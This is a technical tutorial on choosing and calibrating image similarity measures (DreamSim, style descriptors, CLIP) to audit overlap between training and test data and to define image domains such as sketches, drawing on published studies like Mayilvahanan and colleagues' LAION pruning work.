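In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure differences in pose, layout and content, which small patches cannot show. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make three images from one prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category, and asked people which of two was more like the third. They began with 100,000 triplets and, over ten rounds, dropped any on which people disagreed. The remaining 20,019 triplets, with about seven unanimous votes each, form the NIGHTS dataset.

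DreamSim joins the embeddings of three networks: CLIP, its open reimplementation OpenCLIP, and DINO, which learned from images without captions. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their joint embeddings. Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances from the reference image to the two candidates, and let ȳ be 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. Training adjusts under 1% of each network's parameters to minimize

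L = max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁) · ȳ).

The loss is zero once the image that people chose is closer by at least 0.05. DreamSim matched people's choices on 96.2% of triplets held out from training. The three networks combined without this training matched 90.8%.

This figure is not comparable with the roughly 68% for LPIPS on BAPPS, because NIGHTS contains only triplets on which everyone agreed, which makes the maximum possible score 100%. Filtering removed four in five of the original triplets, including the contentious ones.

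Fu and colleagues also altered the images to test what DreamSim responds to. Mirroring the reference image changed its choices least, removing colour or shading changed them more, and the foreground affected them more than the background. Because DreamSim is sensitive to colour, searches that started from a sketch sometimes returned photographs with white or grey backgrounds instead of the right object. On ImageNet-R, though, people shown one neighbour from each of five measures preferred DreamSim's 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7%.

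### Newer tests

DreamSim performed better than its predecessors in several later studies. In MS-GS's shift test, DreamSim's score barely changed. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from real textures with pairs containing one real crop and one imitation. The real pairs scored as closer more consistently with DreamSim than with LPIPS. For *UniSlider* (2026), people judged which of two edits had changed a picture more. DreamSim and a newer measure, TPIPS, matched their judgments best, ahead of LPIPS and CLIP.

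*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TPIPS and ran the hardest test of the older measures. People picked the odd one out of three images, first overall and then separately for aspects such as lighting, pose or background, giving a million judgments in total. The table combines these results with those from the original papers, and all figures are percentages of agreement with people.

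| Measure | BAPPS: distorted patches | NIGHTS: whole images, unanimous cases | Odd one out, overall | Odd one out, all aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 63.1 | 57.3 | – | – |
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 46.2 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 | 50.5 |
| Another person | 73.9 | 100 | – | 67.5 |
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The 70.7% for LPIPS is Fu and colleagues' figure; Wang and colleagues measured 76.4% on the same dataset.

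DreamSim does far better on overall similarity than across individual aspects, as expected of a function that returns the same result whichever aspect is being compared. TPIPS takes the aspect as a text prompt, and the version that turns each image into an embedding reached 64.1% across aspects. An auditor could in principle use it to find training images in the same artistic medium as the dog sketch. However, each aspect needs its own embedding of every training image, which takes a lot of computation at web scale, and other aspects can affect the results. When Wang and colleagues searched for pictures with the same number of objects as a picture of two ducks, TPIPS ranked other pairs of ducks above pairs of other things.

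A measure that agrees with human judgments on one kind of image also may not agree with them on another. *Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) cites a study of 11,524 human judgments of satellite imagery, in which PSNR and SSIM performed near chance. An auditor with unusual images should collect a few hundred human judgments on them before trusting any of these measures.

### Style without content

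A style measure should do the reverse of an object recognizer and ignore what a picture shows. The classic tool is the Gram matrix, which Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced for repainting photographs in the manner of an artist. If F_ik is the strength of feature i at position k in one layer of a network, then

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

Each entry of a picture's Gram matrix records how strongly two features occur together, such as thin dark lines and white surroundings. It sums over all positions and so discards where the features occur. For a pencil drawing of a dog, the matrix keeps the pencil texture but loses the dog's outline. Two pictures have similar styles if their Gram matrices are close.

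Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, instead trained a network to measure style similarity. They define style as the global characteristics that people identify with an artist or movement. They gathered 511,921 LAION images whose captions mention at least one of 3,840 artists, media or movements, and used these mentions as tags. Starting from CLIP, they trained the network to give images with a shared tag similar embeddings, which they call contrastive style descriptors (CSD). They also trained it to match altered versions of the same image, as copy detectors do, but only with flips, rotations and resizing. They left out blurring and recolouring because training on those changes would make the embeddings insensitive to style.

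The test found each query image's nearest neighbour in a database and checked whether the two images had the same style. On WikiArt, the same style meant the same artist, out of 1,119. On DomainNet, it meant the same domain, out of five, and the queries and database contained mostly different objects.

| Embedding | Same artist (WikiArt) | Same domain (DomainNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix (VGG) | 25.9% | – |
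| SSCD, the copy detector | 36.0% | 67.6% |
| CLIP, large | 59.4% | 74.0% |
| CSD, large | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| Chance | 0.09% | 20% |

CSD is the best of these, but more than a fifth of its nearest neighbours on DomainNet came from the wrong domain. This may be partly because of how style is defined. A network that learned to tell Monet from Sisley may also separate two artists' pencil sketches, while a claim about unseen styles needs all sketches in one group. Human judgement is not an obvious standard either. When Somepalli and colleagues asked 30 untrained people to match pictures by the same artist, they did worse than most of the networks.

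### General encoders, and a misleading name

CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 were built for other purposes, and which differences between images they ignore depends on their training. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, which encourages them to retain whatever captions mention, including style ("sketch", "watercolour") as well as objects ("dog"). DINOv2 learns from images alone, largely by matching different crops of the same picture under changes of colour and blur, which favours objects over style.

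A small test on 48 synthetic images fits this account. The images combine four objects, four backgrounds and three styles, and the test scores how well an embedding retrieves images that share one attribute. In Wang and colleagues' table, CLIP scores 13.1 out of 100 for style and 9.4 for objects, SigLIP scores 11.0 and 10.0, and DINOv2 scores 6.8 and 13.5. Because all six scores are low and the test is small, only the direction of the differences is worth remembering. Compared with CSD, however, CLIP still favours content. Given a generated painting of a dog, CLIP tended to retrieve other dogs, while CSD retrieved the same artist's work.

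The word "perceptual" can be confusing because it describes two kinds of similarity metric. LPIPS and DreamSim are perceptual in the sense that researchers fitted them to human judgments. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION in 2023 using a "perceptual similarity" that was not fitted to human judgments. It is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/16+. They support the name by citing the DreamSim paper and showing example pairs, in which images with higher scores do look more alike.

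That paper supports them only in part. Fu and colleagues tested six CLIP and OpenCLIP models, not including ViT-B/16+, and found that the models disagreed with people on 12% to 18% of the triplets on which people were unanimous. The three images in each triplet also came from one prompt, so the test cannot show whether people would find a dog sketch closer to a photograph of a dog or to a sketch of a chair. Pruning a web-scale dataset involves many such comparisons.

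Averages can hide differences between similarity measures. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored illustrations from 32 system configurations against the originals, and the mean DreamSim distances and CLIP similarities had a correlation of −0.982. But pruning removes images one by one, so it depends on the scores of individual pairs, not averages. The 2023 result is best read as being about closeness in a CLIP embedding space, and it is harder to interpret because the model under test was also a CLIP model.

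### One sketch, four training images

Suppose the training set contains four candidates for the nearest neighbour of the dog sketch. The illustrative ranks below follow from how each kind of network learns, and nobody has measured them.

| Training image | Copy detector | Style descriptor | Semantic encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy of the sketch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another sketch of a dog | No match | 2, tied | 2 |
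| Photograph of a dog in the same pose | No match | 4 | 3 |
| Sketch of a chair | No match | 2, tied | 4 |

All three rank the copy first, but only the copy detector scores it far above the rest. The style descriptor should score the second dog and the chair about the same if both drawings use the same pencil technique. If the semantic encoder is CLIP, the last two in its ranking could easily swap places, because CLIP also encodes some style.

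An auditor who uses the semantic encoder to delete the two closest images removes both dog sketches and keeps the chair. An auditor who uses the style descriptor and removes tied images together deletes all the sketches and keeps the photograph. Both could report that they had removed the most similar images, but a model trained on what remains would face a different test in each case.

### Match the measure to the claim

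A copy detector remains the right tool for testing the claim that a model did not memorize its answers. A claim about pictures that people would call unlike anything in the training set needs a measure fitted to people's judgments of whole images. DreamSim is the best established of these measures, and it produces ordinary embeddings, so it works with the same search software as a copy detector. SSIM and LPIPS suit narrower tasks, such as measuring how much a corruption changed test photographs.

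General encoders suit claims about distance in an embedding space, as long as the claim names the encoder. A claim that a style is unseen requires deciding, for every training image, whether it has that style. A style descriptor can help find candidates, but closeness to one test sketch doesn't show whether a training image is a sketch. A claim about recombination needs object and style labels instead of a distance.

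## Measure and calibrate nearest-neighbour similarity

A claim about a test set covers tens of thousands of images, each with its own nearest training image. After choosing a similarity function, an auditor still has to run it over both datasets and work out whether the resulting scores are high or low.

### Take the maximum in both directions

The nearest-neighbour similarity introduced earlier, s_test(t), is the highest similarity between a test item t and any training item. The same idea works in the other direction. If T is the test set, the nearest-neighbour similarity of a training item x is

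s_train(x) = max over t in T of s(t, x).

A toy example with invented similarities shows how they differ.

| | Drawing of a dog | Photograph of a dog | Sketch of a teapot | Street map | s_test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sketch of a dog | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Test sketch of a chair | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| s_train | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.22 | |

An OOD claim should be based on s_test, the highest value in each row, because it measures how similar each test image is to its nearest training image. The highest value in each column, s_train, ranks the training images by their closeness to the test set, which helps an auditor decide what to inspect or delete. The average of s_train is poor evidence for an OOD claim because adding ten million street maps to the training set would lower it a lot, even though the dog sketch would still have a neighbour at 0.82.

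Deleting everything above a chosen similarity requires s_train or the full table. A list of nearest neighbours is not enough, because it can omit other items above the threshold. If the auditor deletes only the drawing of a dog, for example, the photograph becomes the dog sketch's nearest neighbour, with a similarity of 0.61.

### From images to a histogram

The auditor first runs every test and training image through the same measuring encoder, with the same resizing and cropping. At 512 numbers per image and two bytes per number, 400 million embeddings take up about 410 gigabytes. The embeddings published with LAION-400M save most of this work, but only if the auditor encodes the test images with the same CLIP model.

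Next, the auditor divides each embedding by its length. The dot product of two normalized embeddings is their cosine similarity, and their straight-line distance follows from it:

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2s(a, b).

Unless embeddings are scaled to unit length, a dot-product search favours training images with long embeddings, whatever they show. The near-duplicate counts for LAION-400M used a distance threshold of 0.05. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95 if distance means one minus cosine similarity, but about 0.999 if it means straight-line distance between the scaled embeddings, so an auditor should specify which distance a threshold uses.

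An approximate search index can miss a test image's true nearest neighbour and return a less similar training image. If the auditor recomputes the final similarities from the full embeddings, these errors can only make the training set look farther from the test set than it is, which favours the OOD claim. The auditor can estimate the size of this bias by running an exact nearest-neighbour search for a few hundred random test images and comparing the results with those from the index.

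Exact search is also practical for the whole test set. Comparing the 50,889 images of ImageNet-Sketch with 400 million training images takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which a modern data-centre GPU can do in a few minutes, though reading the embeddings from disk may take longer. The program can compute both s_train and s_test in one pass through the training set. It processes the training images in blocks, recording the highest similarity for each training image and updating the highest so far for each test image.

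Researchers should inspect pairs across the whole range of similarity, not just the most similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew random images from each of their six test sets and displayed each image's nearest neighbours in LAION-400M and ImageNet-Train. They omitted duplicate neighbours, since copies of one popular image could otherwise fill the whole display. They also showed sketches beside their nearest neighbours at several levels of similarity, so readers can see what each level looks like.

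Finally, the auditor plots s_test for all test images as a histogram, because a mean over test images can hide copies, just as a mean over training images can. The mean is 0.85 if every test image has a similarity of 0.85, but also if 5% of the test images have exact copies in the training set and the rest have a similarity of 0.842. Only the second case involves sample contamination. When comparing two training sets, subtracting the two similarities for each test image also helps, because the two histograms can coincide even if half the test images are closer to one training set and half to the other.

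### Why a cosine of 0.8 means nothing alone

The copy thresholds in *DataComp* showed that a similarity of 0.8 can suggest a copy in one network's embedding space but not in another's. The scales differ because training does not fix them. In the basic loss for SSCD, the copy detector described earlier, adding a constant c to every similarity multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, exp(c/τ), which cancels out. The loss therefore depends on how much more similar an image is to its partner than to other images, not on the absolute similarities. CLIP's training constrains the scale of image-to-image similarity even less, because it compares images only with captions and does not directly optimize the cosine between two images.

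Encoders can still agree on which test images have close neighbours. Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed the similarity of each test image to ImageNet-Train with their usual encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16+, and with a much larger CLIP model, ViT-L-14. The correlation between the two sets of similarities ranged from 0.80 for ObjectNet to 0.93 for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, and the histograms looked much alike. However, both encoders are CLIP models, so DINOv2 or a copy detector might order the images differently.

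### Larger training sets look closer

Even with one encoder, the size of the training set affects the result. If a small training set D_S is part of a larger one D_L, then for every test item

s_test(t; D_S) ≤ s_test(t; D_L),

because a maximum cannot fall when more items enter the comparison. Adding data can leave a test image's nearest-neighbour similarity unchanged or raise it.

The effect is large at web scale, even when the extra data are of the same kind. Suppose that one image in 100 million on the web is more similar to the dog sketch than some value v. The chance that a random sample of n images contains at least one of them is

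1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ.

This probability is 1.3% for 1.28 million images, the size of ImageNet-Train, and 98% for 400 million. The larger sample would almost certainly appear closer to the sketch by nearest-neighbour similarity, even though both samples came from the same source.

Whether to control for training-set size depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a particular model has seen, the auditor should use the full training set. If the claim is that one source resembles the test set more than another, the auditor should compare random samples of equal size from both and repeat the draw a few times. A smaller dataset can still be closer to the test set. ImageNet-Train is closer to ImageNet-Val than LAION-400M is, although LAION-400M is about 300 times larger.

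The maximum also does not show how many other training images are nearly as close. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION images that were closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet-Train was, which equalized the nearest neighbours but left LAION with many more images almost as close. About 8.9 million of the remaining LAION images came within 10% of the similarity limit for a sketch, compared with about 131,000 images in ImageNet-Train. A model could learn a lot from those images, but s_test would not reflect them. The number of training images above a stated similarity would reflect them, as would the average similarity of the 100 nearest.

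### Compare with held-out data

One way to interpret a similarity score is to compare it with the score for fresh data from the training source. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* to check whether their image generator, trained on ImageNet, was reproducing its training images. For each generated image, they used CLIP to find the most similar of the 1.28 million training images, then averaged the similarities. They did the same for ImageNet's validation photographs to get a baseline for images that were not copied from the training set.

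| Images compared with ImageNet's training set | Average nearest-neighbour similarity |
|---|---|
| SiT, an earlier generator | 0.845 |
| Deng and colleagues' generator | 0.850 |
| SiT with stronger guidance | 0.870 |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 0.890 |

Ordinary photographs from the same source are even closer to the training set than the generated images, which score 0.850, so Deng and colleagues concluded that their generator was not memorizing. Without that comparison, 0.850 might look like evidence of copying. By the same comparison, a raw similarity of 0.8 would be low for this encoder and training set.

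Ruling out copies requires the whole distribution of similarities, because a mean of 0.85 is compatible with one picture in twenty being an exact copy, as the earlier example shows. Similarity can also be low for reasons other than originality, such as visible flaws in the generated pictures. Guidance, a setting that makes generated images fit their class more strongly, changed SiT's average by 0.025, more than half the 0.040 gap between Deng and colleagues' generator and the validation photographs. Similarity therefore seems to depend partly on how typical a picture is.

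The reference isn't perfectly clean either, because 2.67% of the validation photographs have near-duplicates in the training set. If those have a similarity of about 1, the average for the others is

(0.890 − 0.0267) / 0.9733 ≈ 0.887.

The correction is too small to matter here, but it could matter a great deal for a web-scale training set. Removing copies and very similar images halved LAION-400M, so many images held out at random would have a near-copy in the rest. An auditor should group such images first and hold out whole groups.

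A held-out reference also works for single images. If 97% of the held-out images have a closer training neighbour than the dog sketch does, the sketch is unusually far from the training data. The auditor can report what share of the test set is at least that far away, without assuming that equal differences in cosine similarity represent equal differences in how alike the images are.

### Add a ceiling

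Held-out data mark the near end of the scale. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, added a far end. They trained vision-language models to work out a hidden rule from a few example images, using polygons, coloured grids, number puzzles and other synthetic pictures. Their claim was that the skill carried over to benchmarks with different images. To check the separation, they embedded the training and benchmark images with SigLIP and measured distances from each of the five training sources. The floor was the distance to held-out images from the same source, and the ceiling was the distance to photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. If d is the distance from the training source to the benchmark, the natural formula with these two anchors is

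calibrated distance = (d − d_floor) / (d_ceiling − d_floor).

At 0%, a benchmark is as close as more of the same data, and at 100% it is as far away as the photographs.

Nearly all the benchmarks had a distance of 70–170% from their nearest training source. The exceptions were tasks built on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects that was also a training source. Their distance was 8%, and 93% of their images had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to at least one training image. Shabtay and colleagues excluded these tasks from the evaluation.

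The same formula works with nearest-neighbour similarity s if distance is 1 − s. Suppose a test set has an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.80 with each of two encoders, A and B. This value and the other similarities in this table are invented, except A's held-out value, which comes from the ImageNet validation photographs.

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.80 | 0.80 |
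| Held-out data (floor) | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated images (ceiling) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated distance | 20% | −40% |

For encoder A the distances are 0.20, 0.11 and 0.55, so the calibrated value is

(0.20 − 0.11) / (0.55 − 0.11) ≈ 20%.

A nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.80 puts the test set 20% of the way from fresh data from the training source to unrelated data. With encoder B, the same similarity gives −40%, which would mean that the test set is closer to the training data than fresh data from the same source is. That is a reason to look for copies between the training and test sets.

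The percentage depends on the anchors, and a more distant ceiling makes it smaller. If the auditor had picked unrelated images with a similarity of 0.65 instead of 0.45, encoder A's result would be 38% instead of 20%. Photographs presumably look very different from polygons and grids, so 70% is a substantial distance in Shabtay and colleagues' case. The anchors should also have the same form as the measurement. Shabtay and colleagues' floor is a distance between centroids (average embeddings), and a few copied images barely move an average. The share of images above 0.95 is a useful supplement because it comes from individual nearest neighbours.

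Shabtay and colleagues overstate one point when they describe the benchmarks as closer to unrelated photographs than to the training data. The calibration compares the training data's distance to the benchmark with its distance to the photographs. It does not measure the distance between the benchmark and the photographs, which could also be large.

Visual distance also doesn't measure how similar the tasks are. One training source consists of arithmetic puzzles with numbers on triangles, and two of the benchmark tasks require working out an arithmetic operation from examples. When Shabtay and colleagues left this source out of ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on five benchmark tasks fell by 10.2 points, far more than when they left out any other source. Some of the source's benefit may therefore come from practice with similar rules, which visual distance would not detect.

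### Accuracy rises with similarity

Per-image similarities make it easy to check whether a model does better on test images with close neighbours in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted ImageNet-Sketch images into bins 0.05 wide by their nearest-neighbour similarity to LAION, and computed the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP model in each bin. Accuracy rose from about 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to as much as 69% near 1. It also rose with similarity on the other ImageNet test sets and on photographs of celebrities and birds.

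The correlation is between bin averages, which are less scattered than the results for individual images. An image's similarity affects the probability of an outcome but does not determine it.

Close neighbours are unlikely to explain all of CLIP's lead over older models. At the low end of the curve, where sketches have no real counterpart in LAION, CLIP's accuracy was still 35%, compared with 27.6% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on all sketches. If the sketches without a counterpart are also harder than average, the ResNet would probably score below 27.6% on them. LAION's many other sketches may still have helped CLIP.

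### Check whether the similar items are simply easier

The rise from 35% to 69% may overstate the benefit of having similar training images, because sketches with close neighbours, like those with copies, may be easier in the first place. A clean drawing of a popular subject probably has more lookalikes on the web than a cluttered drawing of an obscure tool. Similarity and accuracy would then rise together even if the model had learned nothing from the lookalikes.

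*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text classifier built at PayPal to sort records of AI coding sessions. The model reads a short automatic summary of each session and answers three questions, including whether the session is mainly coding work. A larger model supplied the reference answers. After training, the team found that 56 of the 200 held-out sessions overlapped with the training data. Half of them had been in an earlier training set that the team reused, and the other half had the same summary as a different session in the training data.

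The usual comparison, between the trained model's accuracy on the 56 overlapping sessions and on the other 144, would not isolate the effect of contamination, because the overlapping sessions must have been easier. Weng and colleagues also had results for a zero-shot system, the publicly released version of a 4-billion-parameter judge, which had no training on their task and had never seen any of the sessions. It answered the coding question correctly for 83.9% of the overlapping sessions and 68.1% of the others. The table adds two trained models and a fixed rule that labels a session as coding if it touched any files or used an editing tool. For these three, the accuracy on the overlapping sessions is derived from the published figures for all 200 sessions and for the other 144.

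| System | 56 overlapping sessions | 144 other sessions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no learning | 89.3% | 67.4% | 22 |
| Zero-shot, not trained on the task | 83.9% | 68.1% | 16 |
| Trained, 4 billion parameters | 92.9% | 81.9% | 11 |
| Trained, 27 billion parameters | 92.9% | 79.2% | 14 |

The two systems that could not have benefited from the overlap have the largest gaps. One likely reason is that sessions with identical summaries tend to be short and plain, and such sessions are easy to classify.

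This suggests a control for any comparison of similar and dissimilar test items. Researchers can run the same comparison on a model that was not trained on the data in question, and subtract its score gap from that of the model under test.

effect of overlap ≈ (gap of the evaluated model) − (gap of the control).

For the smaller trained model this gives 11 − 16 = −5 points, so there is no sign that overlap inflated its score. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of around 8 points if the two systems make their mistakes independently. It also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as a share of errors removed. Training removed 5 of the zero-shot system's 9 errors on the overlapping sessions (56%) and 20 of its 46 errors on the others (43%), so by the second measure it helped slightly more where there was overlap. Both calculations are worth reporting when a control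 is already right on most of the similar items.

The same control would work for CLIP. An auditor could group the sketches by their similarity to LAION, using the same bins, and score a model that never trained on LAION, such as the ResNet-101. If, for example, its accuracy rose from 15% in the lowest bin to 40% in the highest, that 25-point rise would account for most of CLIP's 34-point rise, leaving 9 points that might come from similar training images. If its accuracy were flat across the bins, the difficulty of the sketches would poorly explain CLIP's curve.

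The control model must not have been trained on the similar data. ImageNet-Train has near-duplicates of only 18 sketches, so the ResNet is a reasonable choice, but a CLIP model trained on another crawl of the web would probably have been trained on many of the same pictures. The images that are difficult for the control may also differ from those that are difficult for the model being tested. A ResNet that relies on colour and texture may fail on nearly all sketches, clean or cluttered, and its flat curve would then make the effect of similar data look larger than it is. Using several kinds of control reduces this risk, as does comparing sketches within one class, so that dogs are not compared with obscure tools. A more direct test is to remove the similar images and retrain the model, which changes the training data but not the difficulty of the test images.

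## Define a domain and find how much of it the training data contain

To check a claim that a model can handle an unseen style, an auditor has to count every training image in that style, including those a nearest-neighbour search misses. This requires a definition that people can apply to individual images and a classifier that can reproduce their judgements across hundreds of millions of images.

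### A domain has no natural edge

The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) defines a domain as data sampled from one joint distribution of inputs and labels. This definition is convenient for proofs, but any collection of images satisfies it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accepts a dataset's name as a domain label, as well as styles such as "Cartoon" and "Sketch".

Researchers define domains to suit their question. In *NICO++* (2022), the domains are contexts such as "on grass" and "in water", so a dog on a lawn and the same dog in a river belong to different domains. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues split photographs of shop fronts by country, year and camera. Kempf and colleagues treat sketches, paintings, clipart and doodles as separate domains, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) group them all into one domain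 of renditions. The choice can determine whether a claim of generalization is true. If a model trained on photographs and clipart recognizes a sketch of a dog, it has generalized to an unseen domain by Kempf and colleagues' definition but not by Mayilvahanan and colleagues'.

Many test sets use a search term as the working definition of a domain. Peng, Huang and colleagues built most of DomainNet by typing a category and a style, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines (*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, 2018). Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing outliers and kept 423,500 of 1.2 million images. The images in ImageNet-Sketch come from Google searches for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted to black-and-white results. According to *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), its creators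 then deleted images that were irrelevant or of the wrong class by hand.

The facts about an image don't always determine which domain it belongs to. The search terms for ImageNet-R included "painting" and "cartoon", but also "tattoo", "toy", "sculpture" and "plush object". A picture of a plush dog is both a rendition of a dog and an ordinary photograph of a toy. Similarly, a tattoo is a drawing on photographed skin, a logo on a shoe is a graphic inside a photograph, and a sketch may be posted online as a photograph that also shows the bedsheet it is lying on.

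ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in difficulty rather than style. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, deleted those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which the networks misclassified 8,925, and they picked 80 of these. If a model trained on photographs does well on ImageNet-A, that does not show it can handle a new style.

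### Networks find differences that nobody means by "domain"

One way to avoid having to define a domain is to train a network to tell two collections apart, and to call them different domains if it succeeds. But the network nearly always succeeds, so this test would count almost any two collections as different domains. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing and an average of 45.4% for the 20 people who tried the same task.

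In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) traced much of this success to image resolution. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them all to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of the original size. When they generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, three networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the traces, by shrinking each image, enlarging it again and keeping the difference from the original. Accuracy was 88% to 89%, slightly higher than on the images themselves. Resolution probably doesn't explain all of the success, because accuracy was still 68% to 72% after an extra resizing step weakened the traces.

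Clustering does not solve the problem either, because clusters form around the largest differences in an embedding space, which for DINOv2 are objects and scenes. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped DINOv2 embeddings into three clusters, the clusters matched the three collections for only 47% of images. A simple classifier trained on the same embeddings identified the correct collection for 67%, so their conclusion that the collections differ little in content goes too far. Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu (2025), in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, also cluster image features, because they find that domain labels are often ambiguous or missing. The resulting groups may help a model adapt to new data, but there is no guarantee that one of them will be "sketches", so an auditor with a claim about sketches has to define what counts as a sketch.

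### Write a handbook and label a sample

Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked through the existing test sets and then wrote a handbook for labelling images, mainly by texture. An image that keeps fine-grained texture, such as fur or wood grain, is natural, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. A third class, "ambiguous", covers images with elements of both, images with elements of neither, and images that are mostly text. The handbook also gives rules for many borderline cases.

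| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| Photograph with a watermark or text on it | Natural |
| Object with a common logo, such as Nike's | Natural |
| Sign with a human symbol, such as a walking signal | Natural |
| Blurry or grainy photograph that keeps its texture | Natural |
| Stylized object on a wall or bedsheet | Rendition |
| Book or film cover with a stylized picture | Rendition |
| Photograph altered so much that it loses significant texture | Rendition |
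| Tattoo with the hand or back clearly visible | Ambiguous |
| Sculpture with real objects around it | Ambiguous |
| Real scene with a distinct drawn logo | Ambiguous |

Some of the rules are hard to tell apart. For example, a degraded picture is labeled a rendition if it has lost significant texture but ambiguous if it preserves little texture, so two careful people could easily label the same picture differently.

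One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, the deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. A rough classifier sorted the images first, and the annotator then corrected its labels, viewing 25 images at a time. At 750 to 1,000 images an hour, the LAION sample took about 19 to 25 hours. Most audits can spare that much time, but at that speed the suggested labels may sway the annotator in doubtful cases. The LAION sample contained 9,268 natural images (48.8%), 4,978 renditions (26.2%) and 4,754 ambiguous images (25.0%).

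As a check, two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images. The majority label agreed with the original one for 93% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds if, as seems likely, the original label was one of the three votes. It would then lose only when both newcomers rejected it. If each newcomer agreed with the original label with probability a, independently of the other, at least one would agree with probability

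1 − (1 − a)².

This reaches 93% when a is only about 74%. People tend to disagree about the same difficult images, so the true figure is probably higher, but pairwise agreement would be more informative. All three annotators co-authored the study, so the check does not show whether outsiders would read the handbook the same way.

### Train several classifiers and set a strict threshold

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used 13,000 of the labelled LAION images for training, 3,000 for choosing a classifier and its threshold (the validation set), and 3,000 for testing. The validation and test sets each contain 1,000 images per class. All four methods they compared start from a CLIP image network.

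- Fine-tuning continues to train the network, with a new output layer, to sort images into the three classes.
- Density ratios come from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024). A network learns to distinguish two groups of images, and its output yields an estimate of how much more likely an image is in one group than in the other.
- Style descriptors are the embeddings that Somepalli and colleagues trained to capture artistic style. An image counts as a rendition, for example, if at least one of its k nearest labelled neighbours is a rendition.
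- Centroids are the average embeddings of the three classes, and an image goes to the class with the nearest one.

The density-ratio method rests on a short calculation. If a classifier has trained on equal numbers from two groups, A and B, and gives an image x the probability q(x) of coming from A, then

p_A(x) / p_B(x) = q(x) / (1 − q(x)).

The original method sets aside images for which this ratio is below 0.2, meaning q is below 1/6. It works only if the classifier is calibrated. For example, about 30% of the images that it gives a 30% probability of coming from A should come from A.

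Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases found. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted training sets as pure as possible, so they set each classifier's threshold to reach 98% precision on the validation set, then chose the method with the highest recall. The density-ratio and style-descriptor methods each produced two classifiers, and the table shows the better of each pair.

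| Method, at 98% validation precision | Recall, natural images | Recall, renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41% | 27% |
| Density ratios | 8% | 35% |
| Style descriptors | 26% | 26% |
| Centroids | 35% | 11% |

They chose fine-tuning for natural images and density ratios for renditions. Requiring high purity excludes many relevant images, and even these two methods miss 59% of the natural images and 65% of the renditions in the validation set.

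Recall also varies within the rendition domain. The chosen rendition classifier finds 71% of the renditions in ImageNet-Sketch but only 33% of those in DomainNet's doodles, probably because doodles made of a few rough lines look unlike most drawings in LAION. An auditor who cares about one kind of rendition should measure recall on that kind.

### Count the training images in each domain

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran both classifiers over LAION-200M and counted an image as ambiguous if the two disagreed. At the strict thresholds, the classifiers labelled 56.7 million images as natural and 15.7 million as renditions, and these became two new training sets, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. The other 127 million images went into neither. Most of them were left out because the classifiers were not confident enough about them, not because they were ambiguous in the handbook's sense, which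 applied to only a quarter of the hand-labelled sample.

The table gives the shares at the strict and default thresholds. "Pruned LAION" is the training set from the 2023 study, without the images closest to six test sets.

| Training set | Natural, strict | Natural, default | Rendition, strict | Rendition, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 28.4% | 60.7% | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| Pruned LAION | 29.6% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
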